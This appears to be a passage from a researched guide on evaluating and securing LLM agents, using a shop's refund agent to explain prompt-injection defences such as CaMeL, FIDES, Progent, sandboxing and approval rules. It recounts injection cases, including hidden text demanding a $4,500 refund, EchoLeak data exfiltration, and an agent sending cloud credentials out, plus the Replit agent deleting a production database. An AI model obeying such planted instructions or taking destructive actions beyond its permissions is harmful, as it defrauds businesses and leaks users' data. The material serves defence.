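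Rerunning only the failed tests after editing a prompt is misleading, because the results will usually improve even if the edit did nothing. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents repeated 50 benchmark tasks. They tended to do worse on tasks they had passed the first time and better on tasks they had failed, although nothing had changed. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once over five repeats, only 12 passed every time.

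### Choosing a subset of the tests

Running every test after every edit can be expensive. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn et al., 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing a subset of the tests without running the agent first. It uses published results from ten benchmarks, each covering 12 to 101 agents, to see how well each subset would have worked.

The best method depended on the purpose. These are the median results for 13 agents on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems:

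| How the tasks were chosen | Error in the estimated success rate | Failures found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 |
| In turn from each category of task | 1.8 points | 29 | $47 |
| Hardest first, as rated by a model | 25.8 points | 53 | $80 |

The full set costs about $225 to run. Choosing hard tasks revealed almost twice as many failures as choosing tasks at random, but it made the agents look much worse than they were. Hard tasks also take longer, so they cost more to run. The difficulty ratings cost about $8 for this benchmark, and builders can reuse them for every agent they test.

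Choosing by category gave the most accurate estimate on five of the ten benchmarks, but it was sometimes worse than random choice. On a set of competitive programming problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. This may be because taking tasks from each category in turn gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Subsets of small test sets also contained too few tasks. A 20% subset of the τ-bench airline tasks had only ten, and random choice was off by 10.8 points. Asgari and colleagues used all 50 of those tasks, including the ones with errors.

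The researchers did not rerun any agents, so the savings are estimates from past costs. The difference between finding failures and estimating a success rate is still large enough to guide a builder. After a small prompt edit, the shop could run one subset spread across types of complaint and another made up of hard emails, and report the two scores separately. It should always include the tests for wrong payments and leaked data, even if the selection method leaves them out, and run the full set before a release.

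### How many runs a release needs

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to production. They don't propose specific numbers, since these depend on what a failure costs. The shop might start with the following, where every figure is only an example:

| Test | Requirement for release |
|---|---|
| 100 ordinary emails, five runs each | At least 90% of runs correct, and at least 80 emails correct in all five |
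| The same emails, reworded | Success within five points of the original wording |
| Injected faults | No duplicate or invented refunds |
| 300 different emails checked for rule violations | No violations |

The last requirement is weaker than it looks because, as with failed attacks, 300 independent runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). At 200 emails a day, that rate would mean an average of almost two violations a day. As a rule of thumb, if n runs produce no violations, the true rate could be as high as 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. One violation in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

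Small tests leave far more uncertainty. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), GPT-4o failed to complete 39% of 18 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 61%.

The runs also need to be independent, and the test emails need to resemble the shop's real mail. Running ten emails 30 times each produces 300 results, but they provide almost no information about how the agent handles other kinds of email. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of one task from variation between tasks. Repeating the same emails reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs, so once the shop has run each email a few times, testing new emails is usually more useful than repeating the old ones.

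An agent that acts without review needs stricter thresholds. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own, because a person can catch an assistant's mistakes. The shop can therefore start with an agent that only drafts refunds, but it can't relax the thresholds very far, because reviewers can miss mistakes. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, fewer than one in seven people rejected a dangerous command.

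No set of tests will match real use exactly, so the shop should keep counting failures after a gradual release and divide them by the number of emails handled. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 cases in which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox recorded only 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, and its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. The review found no comparable public record linking agents' failures to the amount of use. It also notes that most studies of agent reliability use simulated tasks or invented faults, so their failure rates may not apply to real products.

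Testing is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. The shop would need about three million error-free runs to show that the agent pays a $4,500 refund for a $45 lamp less than once in a million emails. It is much easier to have the refund tool reject any amount larger than the customer's payment, and to test that rule directly.

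## Agent designs that limit attacks by construction

A refund tool can be built to reject any amount above the customer's payment, whatever the model does. Some researchers want a similar guarantee for everything an agent does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its environment. The agent's output must also be safe, because a link in a reply can leak private data.

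In the ordinary agent loop, the model reads the customer's email and then chooses the next tool call, so the shop depends on the model to ignore the white text. A builder who follows the principle chooses the tool calls before any model sees the email, or lets the email affect them only through a restricted format that code can check. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but the protection comes from the code around it, which programmers can inspect and test.

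Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Each of the designs they propose therefore rules out some tasks.

### Six design patterns

The paper describes six patterns and tries them on ten example applications.

- *Action selector.* The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer asks where their lamp is, and the model picks "send a link to the latest order". Text planted in the order data can't reach the model. The builder has to write every action in advance, though, and a customer with an unforeseen request gets no help. The pattern suits a chat window that handles a few common requests.

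- *Plan then execute.* The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and the harness runs only those calls. Asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, an assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another call, although it can rewrite the message. The pattern works badly when each step depends on what the last one found. Permitted tools can also do harm: an agent that has committed to finding and moving files might still move confidential ones to a public drive.

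- *Map-reduce.* Separate copies of a model each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Code or another model then combines the answers. If an agent is collecting this month's invoices, a malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice but can't affect how the agent treats the other files. This is a good way to screen job applications, and a poor one for questions that require reading several documents together.

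- *Dual LLM.* A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. This suits an email assistant, which rarely needs to take new instructions from the mail it reads. The attacker can still influence what is in the variable, for example by getting the quarantined model to hide private details in a draft reply, using characters that don't show on the screen.

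- *Code then execute.* The model writes a complete program that calls tools and hands untrusted text to models without tools. A program can express more than a list of calls can, but the model has to get it right before seeing the data. The paper suggests this for email and booking assistants.

- *Context minimisation.* The harness deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a request. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model writes a database query, the harness removes the message, and the model then presents the results without it. This helps against some direct injections, which most of the other patterns don't address. The reply can't reflect anything the customer said that didn't make it into the query.

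### Two of the patterns in the support agent

With plan-then-execute, the shop's programmers could set four steps in advance: read the newest email, look up the order, refund it, and reply. The white text could no longer make the agent open another customer's record or save a false note in its memory, because neither step is in the plan. But the plan does include a refund, so if the email supplies the order number and the amount, the attacker can still ask for $4,500 or a refund on someone else's order.

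The refund tool therefore still needs its limit at what the customer paid, and it also needs a rule in code that the order must belong to the sender. The sender's address needs checking too, since anyone can forge one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) mention in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that mail servers can authenticate addresses through a policy standard called DMARC. With these checks, the most an attacker can obtain through the white text is a $45 refund for a lamp they really bought.

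A fixed list of steps also can't include the decision about whether to pay, because that depends on what the customer wrote. The dual LLM pattern handles this better. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a four-digit order number and one reason from a short list, such as "arrived broken" or "arrived late". The harness rejects any other output. Ordinary code, or the privileged model, then decides using the reason and the order record, and never receives the line about a manager's approval.

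The restriction also affects honest customers. If a customer writes that their lamp arrived broken and that they would prefer a blue one, the agent will ignore the preference unless the list includes an option to send unusual requests to staff.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds labels to the data. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen little progress towards a robust solution in two and a half years, and that CaMeL finally bucked the trend. It works in five steps:

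1. The privileged model receives the trusted request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted text. It writes a program to carry out the request.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the answer as a value.
4. The interpreter attaches labels called *capabilities* to every value. They record where it came from and who may receive it. A value calculated from other values carries their labels too.
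5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against the builder's policy for that tool. It makes the call only if the policy permits it.

For the support agent, the program might look like this:

```
email  = read_newest_email()
number = ask_quarantined("Which order is this about?", email.body)
reason = ask_quarantined("Pick a reason from the list", email.body)
order  = look_up_order(number)
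if reason == "arrived broken":
    issue_refund(order.id, order.amount_paid)
```

If the white text fools the quarantined model, `number` might contain a sentence about a manager's approval. The program would look up that sentence as an order number and find nothing, and no model with access to tools would read it as an instruction.

The labels protect the shop if the program is badly written. If the privileged model had written a line that took the refund amount from the email, the label would show that the amount came from a stranger, and a policy that accepts amounts only from the order database would block the refund. A $200 cap alone would allow any amount up to $200, regardless of where it came from.

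The policy has to be fairly precise. The order number also comes from the email, so a rule against any argument that came from a stranger would block every refund. The shop would have to allow an order number from an email if the order belongs to the authenticated sender. The builder writes these rules, and CaMeL enforces them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL as claiming "provable" security. Any such proof can show that CaMeL enforces the policies, but not that the shop chose the right ones.

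The support agent does the same job for every email, so its programmers may not need a model to write the program each time and could instead write it once by hand and review it. Most of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* already map out their agents' tasks in advance. These teams would get much of the same protection if their code enforced the order of the steps and kept untrusted text away from any model that can call tools.

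### Information-flow control in FIDES

CaMeL's labels are a form of *information-flow control*, a technique from the 1970s in which software tracks where data came from and where it may go. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES around it. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels:

- An *integrity* label says whether the data is trusted. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.
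- A *confidentiality* label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both: {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A builder can then enforce two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and its arguments depend only on trusted data. The second, a confidentiality policy, allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. This doesn't stop an injection by itself, but it limits what an injected agent can leak.

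Under the integrity policy, an ordinary agent can take no consequential action after reading a single email, because everything in its context then counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by moving untrusted content into variables and leaving trusted content visible. If the planning model needs information from a hidden email, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. FIDES records that form in the label, so a policy can refuse untrusted free text but accept an untrusted yes or no, because a single yes or no is very unlikely to carry an injection.

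Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES with its policy checks switched off let 21 through. A much simpler defence, in which the model discards the tools it doesn't need before starting, let 20 through. No injection succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on, or against an ordinary agent with the same checks.

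The researchers reached those totals after reviewing AgentDojo's verdicts by hand. They excluded some cases, including attacks that tampered with the wording of the answer given to the user but didn't change what the agent did or leak anything.

They also marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels were certain to cover every attack in the test. The shop's programmers would have to work out where an attacker could write without a list of attacks to work from.

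The checks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

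FIDES lost fewer tasks to the checks overall, but it still completed far fewer than an unprotected agent. The policy deliberately blocked some tasks, including many banking tasks that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made a needless call that brought untrusted data into its context. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they still couldn't complete the tasks that the policy rules out.

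### Progent and policies that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and places a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. The checkpoint blocks any call that no rule allows. For the lamp email, the rules might allow any order lookup but limit refunds to order 4417 and a maximum of $45.

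Nobody can write those rules before the email arrives, so Progent has a language model draft a policy from the user's task and propose changes as the agent gathers more information. An injection could manipulate that model too. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether each proposed change would permit anything the current policy forbids. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval, so an attacker who manipulates the model still can't use a policy change to silently expand the agent's permissions.

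On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that Progent depends on a model to filter out malicious instructions during policy updates. The solver largely addresses the second objection if someone reviews each new permission. But Progent also lets a builder approve all new permissions automatically, and an attacker who fools the model then gets whatever permission it proposes.

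The solver also can't check whether a narrower policy is the right one. Suppose the shop's first policy allows a refund of up to $200 on any order. After reading a malicious email, the model narrows it to a $190 refund on the attacker's order. The solver accepts the change immediately because the old policy already allowed that refund. The initial policy therefore has to be tight enough that the worst action it permits is tolerable.

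### An attempt to define agent security

Each of these systems enforces its own idea of a safe action. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, propose a general definition. They argue that no action is safe or unsafe by itself. Deleting a file is fine if the user asked for it, and a breach if a web page did. They call an action secure if it has four properties:

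- *Task alignment*: the agent is still working towards a permitted goal that the user set.
- *Action alignment*: this particular action serves that goal.
- *Source authorisation*: the instructions behind the action came from someone entitled to give them.
- *Data isolation*: information moves only where permissions allow.

Under this definition, an indirect prompt injection must come from an unauthorised source and request an action that doesn't serve the user's goal, so an instruction from a stranger isn't always an attack. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the agent should obey the line that says to bake at 350°F. A customer's request for a refund on a broken lamp is also legitimate, but the hidden line asking for $4,500 is an injection.

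However, the paper's formula has a flaw. Its source authorisation condition holds if the source is authenticated *or* the action serves the goal. Action alignment already requires the action to serve the goal, so the source condition excludes no further actions. In one of the paper's own examples, a recipe page tells the agent which payment card to use. The paper counts this as a violation, but the formula would classify the purchase as secure because buying the ingredients serves the user's goal. CaMeL and FIDES policies can handle this case by requiring certain arguments, such as a payment card or bank account, to come from a trusted source.

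The definition also relies on ideal functions that nobody can fully implement. One identifies which inputs caused an action, another traces each input to its source, and others determine whether an action serves the user's goal. Software can track sources with labels, as FIDES does. But deciding whether a refund serves the shop's goal takes judgement, so builders would usually have to use a model, which an attacker may be able to fool.

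Siu and colleagues say that all the documented attacks in the 87 papers they analysed violate at least one of the four properties, but they don't claim that the list is complete. Some harm comes only from a combination of steps that each serve a legitimate purpose, as when an agent copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later makes the repository public. The framework also covers only one agent acting for one user, and doesn't specify how permissions should pass between agents. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) nonetheless argues that the field should make the same four properties the core of its definition of agent security. For now, the properties are more useful to a builder as questions for a design review than as something to program directly.

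### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Builders can apply two rules of thumb without any formal machinery. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns against the combination of three capabilities that he also blamed for EchoLeak. Meta's security guidance, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), builds on his idea and widens it:

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
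| What the agent reads | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| What it can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What it can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state |
| Harm the rule addresses | Theft of data | The most serious results of prompt injection, including unwanted actions |
| Advice | Avoid having all three | Have at most two in one session, or add human approval or another reliable check |

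Willison addresses his warning mainly to end users who connect tools from different sources. He notes that builders have other options, including the design patterns, but that these don't help people who combine tools themselves.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could satisfy its rule by either reading mail only from trusted senders, running in a test environment with no sensitive data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For instance, it could research a question on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

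The trifecta doesn't cover theft of money. Suppose the shop's programmers stop the support agent from sending any messages and have staff write the replies. The agent can no longer email customers' data out, so it satisfies Willison's rule, but it can still refund $4,500 for a lamp. The Rule of Two does cover this case, because the agent reads strangers' mail, has access to the payment system and can change its state. The shop can't remove any of the three without giving up automatic refunds, so it needs approval or a reliable check. The rule in the refund tool can reliably check the amount and who owns the order, but not the reason for the refund.

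The Rule of Two doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. Published accounts of the Replit incident describe no attacker and no planted text. The agent had only two of the three properties, access to a production database and permission to change it, and it still deleted the data. Meta also excludes less serious results of an injection from the rule's scope, such as false information in an answer.

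Memory poisoning complicates the phrase "in one session", because an agent can save an attacker's sentence in a harmless session and load it in a later one where the agent can issue refunds. The builder has to treat saved notes as untrusted whenever an outsider could have influenced them.

### What the guarantees depend on

All the guarantees depend on the builder correctly identifying what can be trusted. FIDES assumes that the user's request, the agent's instructions and the tool descriptions are safe. If an employee pastes part of a customer's email into a request, the attacker's text can influence the plan itself. A less obvious mistake would be for the shop to label its whole order database as trusted because it owns the database, even though customers write the comments field. FIDES can label each field separately, but someone has to recognize that the comments field needs its own label.

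The tools must also work as described. The counterfeit Postmark package took legitimate requests to send email and copied every message to an outsider. CaMeL would not have prevented this, because its label check would have found a permitted recipient and allowed the call.

A policy also has to cover every route data can leave by. In their main design, Costa and colleagues check tool calls and treat the agent's answer to its own user as harmless. In EchoLeak, the data left through the answer, when Copilot's application loaded an image from a web address the model had written. A quarantined model that read the attacker's email together with internal documents could produce the same kind of address. Costa and colleagues say builders can also check answers, and any product that displays links or images should.

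Even a correct policy leaves side channels, through which an observer learns something without receiving the data. FIDES blocks *explicit* flows, in which the data itself moves, but not *implicit* ones, in which the agent's behaviour depends on the data. Suppose the support agent checks a confidential list of suspected fraudsters, then refunds most customers at once and refers requests from those on the list to staff. A customer who has to wait may guess that they are on the list, even though it never leaves the shop. Timing can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues decided that blocking implicit flows would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly act on anything confidential.

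One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2²⁰). A builder who exempts such small answers from the normal policy should limit how many an outsider can obtain.

The guarantees mostly don't cover ordinary errors. In one of the banking tasks, FIDES had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's description, which was hidden in a variable. Because the amount was trusted data, the policy allowed the change whether or not the transaction was really suspicious.

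Labels would also fail to prevent the mix-up between cents and dollars that turns a $45 refund into $4,500. The number comes from the shop's database, so it is labeled as trusted. A rule that compares the refund with the same database field will approve the refund because both values are 4500. The refund tool should instead compare the request with the payment provider's record of what the customer paid, with the currency and unit stated.

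Microsoft suggests assuming that a model's mistake or a prompt injection can trigger any action the agent can take for its user. The shop therefore still needs to test a protected agent's reliability, including how often the protection blocks legitimate refunds.

### Whether builders can use these designs yet

McKerchar wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or similar designs, and he listed Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI as examples. He therefore advised companies to assume that an attacker will take control of the model and to limit the damage by other means. Sophos has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells some of those other means, but the claim about adoption fits the finding by Wang, Li and Tian that approaches favoured by researchers remained undeployed.

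SC Media, a security news outlet, reprinted McKerchar's text in August 2026 with the claim unchanged, so the reprint isn't evidence that anyone had checked the claim again.

On 20 May 2026, after McKerchar's article had gone online, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. This made the article partly out of date. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software carries integrity and confidentiality labels through tool calls and checks policies before a sensitive tool runs. Builders can therefore get information-flow control from a major vendor without writing it themselves.

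Agent Framework isn't one of the five products McKerchar named, and its release doesn't show whether any of them has changed or how many builders have switched the feature on. Builders who use it still have to decide which tools are sensitive and which sources to trust. That may take a few days for a narrow job such as refunds. A general-purpose coding agent is much harder to protect this way because its users expect it to read unfamiliar files and act on what it finds.

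## Permissions, isolation, monitoring and recovery in running systems

An agent in daily use needs a login, a way to cope when the payment system stops responding, and an off switch. Software engineers knew how to provide most of this long before agents existed, and these measures help whether or not the agent has a design like CaMeL. OpenAI suggests giving the agent the controls that would apply to a human employee in the same job. A new support employee at the shop would have their own login, a limit on refunds and a manager who checks the large ones.

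The safeguards are easiest to explain by following one refund. On Monday morning, a customer emails that the lamp from order 4417 arrived broken, and the support agent refunds $45.

### What the agent can log in to and read

The agent needs credentials for the order system and the payment provider. If the programmers give it a manager's account, it can do everything the manager can, and nobody can tell from the records whether the manager or the agent issued a refund. A separate account for the agent avoids both problems. When the email arrives, the shop's login service can issue a token that expires after ten minutes and permits only order lookups and refunds. A thief who copies the token has little time to use it, whereas the LiteLLM attackers found credentials that stayed valid for a long time.

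The token should stay out of the model's context and away from any code the model writes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code does this for git. The agent's sandbox contains only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox receives each request, checks details such as whether the agent is changing only its assigned branch, and then adds the real token. Cloudflare offers a similar proxy. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy has to check what each request does as well as where it goes.

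Next, the agent looks up the order. The lookup tool should apply the rights of the person the agent is serving. When the request comes by email, that person is the authenticated sender, so the tool returns only that customer's orders. If an employee asks through the chat window, the tool uses the employee's rights. This filter belongs in the database query, because a record that never enters the model's context can't leak from it. The tool can also leave out fields the model doesn't need, such as the customer's phone number.

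Filtering data by the user's permissions stops one customer from obtaining another's address, but it would not have prevented EchoLeak, since Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Copies of the data need the same filter. If programmers build a search index of old emails for the agent, the index has to apply the same permissions and update them when someone loses access.

### Checking the tool call

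The model now asks for a $45 refund. The harness compares the request with a list of rules and refuses anything that no rule permits, which engineers call *default deny*:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up one of the sender's orders | Allow |
| Refund up to $200, and no more than the sender paid, less earlier refunds | Allow |
| Refund more than $200, within the same limit | Ask staff |
| Anything else | Refuse |

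The last row covers tools added later. If a programmer adds one that edits customers' bank details, for example, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule for it.

The rules must also be kept where neither the agent nor its users can edit them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) ranks the product's controls on this basis, treating an instruction in a project file as a preference, a permission rule as a control and a sandbox as a boundary set by the operating system. It says that users can't switch off a policy managed by the organisation, but can switch off the other three.

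### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

Paying the refund doesn't require a sandbox, because the model only fills in an order number and an amount. But if the customer attaches a photograph of the lamp in an unusual format and the agent writes a short script to convert it, the script should run in a sandbox that contains only the photograph.

A sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out private files, while an agent with unrestricted file access could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

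These limits work even when the model does not recognize an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Blocking access to the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

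The sandbox must also be running before the agent reads anything from outside. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran code before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest attack, the folder's settings file contained the attacker's command, and Claude Code read that file as it started. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such files.

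The support agent only has to reach the order system, the payment provider and the mail service, so the shop can block the rest of its outgoing traffic. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a looser policy for the company's own programmers. Codex can reach expected destinations, can't reach some others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

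Data can still leak through an approved destination. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, had to contact Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy allowed it because the domain was on its list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. The shop's mail service has a similar gap because it can deliver to anyone, so it needs a rule that replies go only to the customer who wrote in.

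A browsing agent needs more protection than a short list of approved domains. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the exact address, which ChatGPT loads automatically only if an independent crawler has already found it on the public web. If an attacker creates a new address to carry a customer's details, it would not be in the crawler's index, so ChatGPT tries another page or warns the user. According to OpenAI, a related check on searches and connected apps either blocks the transfer of information or shows the user what would be sent.

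The check covers only data in the address, and OpenAI notes that the page may still contain misleading instructions. An attacker might also get around it by publishing one page for each letter of the alphabet and having the agent visit them in an order that spells out a secret. Limiting the number of pages the agent can visit per task would slow this attack.

### Approval and the log entry

Under the shop's rules, a $45 refund needs no approval, but a $380 refund for a table needs approval from a member of staff. That approval should cover only that exact payment. If the model then generates a refund call for $480, or for $380 on a different order, the harness has to require a new approval. Approvals should also expire, so that one given on Monday can't release a payment on Friday.

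After the payment, the harness writes a log entry:

```
time       2026-10-05 10:00:11
run        r-58213
trigger    email 88213, sender verified
versions   model, instructions and harness, each with its number
tool call  refund order 4417, $45.00
facts      paid $45.00, already refunded $0.00
rule       refunds up to $200: allowed
approval   not required
key        refund:88213:4417-1
result     paid, provider reference 7F21
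```

The run number appears in every entry for that email, so an investigator can reconstruct the full sequence of events. The harness should write the entries to storage that the agent can add to but not change.

### How a retry pays twice

The key in the log entry is there to prevent a common and expensive mistake. Suppose a programmer writes the refund step like this:

```
for attempt in range(3):
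    try:
        payments.refund(order=4417, amount=45.00, timeout=10)
        break
    except Timeout:
        continue
```

It looks careful, but here is what happens if the provider's reply gets lost:

| Time | Harness | Payment provider |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Asks for a $45 refund | |
| 10:00:02 | | Pays $45, but the reply never arrives |
| 10:00:10 | Stops waiting and sends the request again | |
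| 10:00:11 | Records one refund of $45 | Pays another $45 and replies |

The customer now has $90 and the shop's records show $45. The rule against refunding more than the customer paid doesn't help if it relies on those records, because they didn't include the first refund when the harness sent the second request.

An *idempotency key* solves this. It is a label that the harness sends with the request, and many payment providers accept one. The provider stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the provider returns the stored result without paying again.

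```
key = "refund:" + email_id + ":" + order_item
save(key)
payments.refund(order=4417, amount=45.00, timeout=10,
                idempotency_key=key)
```

The key has to be the same on every attempt, so a new random key generated inside the loop would give no protection. In an agent, the model can retry too. After a timeout message, it may request the refund again, and the harness will treat this as a new tool call. A key built from the email and the item stays the same across these calls. It changes if the customer sends a second email about the same lamp, so the shop still needs the limit on total refunds, preferably checked against the provider's records.

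When a tool call times out, the harness doesn't know whether it worked. If the tool doesn't accept idempotency keys, the harness has to check the outcome before it tries again, and pass the case to staff if it can't tell.

Retries also need a limit and a growing pause between attempts, or they can overload a system that is already struggling. Attempts multiply when several layers retry. If the payment library, the harness and the model each try three times, the provider could receive 27 requests (3 × 3 × 3).

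### Recovery, new versions and the off switch

To resume correctly after a crash just after the refund, the harness needs a *checkpoint*, a saved record of the steps completed so far. It should save the key before it requests the payment and the result afterwards. If it restarts and finds a key without a result, it can safely repeat the request with the same key.

Builders can make many actions reversible. The mail tool can hold each reply for ten minutes before sending it, and a delete tool can move records to an archive. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them, although an agent can do nearly as much damage by overwriting a file. To recover overwritten files, the builder needs backups in an account that the agent has no credentials for. The programmers should practise restoring from these backups, because Lemkin's case showed that what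 an agent says about recovery is unreliable.

The shop should also fix the version of everything it can, including the model. Providers sometimes switch a general model name to a newer version, and using a dated name prevents an unexpected change. Fixed versions eventually cause problems too. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, kept Claude Code at version 2.1.206 to keep its results comparable. When Claude Opus 5 came out, requests to it from that version failed before the agent got any usable response, so the researchers had to make an exception and use 2.1.220.

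A new version of the agent should reach customers in stages. Suppose it wrongly pays a refund for one in every 200 emails. If the shop gives it 5% of its 200 daily emails, it handles ten a day and makes that mistake about once every 20 days, which limits the harm but also makes the error hard to notice. The programmers can learn faster by first running the new version on all 200 emails without letting it pay or reply. Comparing its decisions with the old version's would then reveal the error about once a day.

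The off switch has to work whatever the model does. The harness can check a setting before every tool call, with separate settings for refunds and replies, so that the shop can stop refunds while the agent keeps drafting replies. Revoking the agent's token is a good second method because it works even if the harness is faulty. In Cowork, revoking a session's token leaves the user's own login intact. Emails that arrive during a stop should go to staff, who need to know to expect them.

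### What operators have measured

The advice on retries and backups comes from long experience with other software, and the companies that run large agents have published few numbers about either. They have published more about sandboxes and automated approval, but almost all of that material concerns coding agents, and the companies are reporting on products they sell.

Sandboxes reduce interruptions. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission requests by 84% among its own staff. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures aren't comparable, because the products asked for permission in different situations before sandboxing. Both figures measure convenience, and neither company reported how much harm its sandbox prevented.

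Cursor's team also found that when the sandbox blocked a command, the agent often kept retrying it. The team changed the error message to name the restriction and, in some cases, suggest asking for more access, and the agents recovered much better. The shop's refund tool should likewise give a reason when it refuses a refund, such as "this order belongs to another customer".

Some companies have replaced most human approvals with review by a model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex and illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Without the reviewing model, the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals,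 so people had to step in for only the remaining three.

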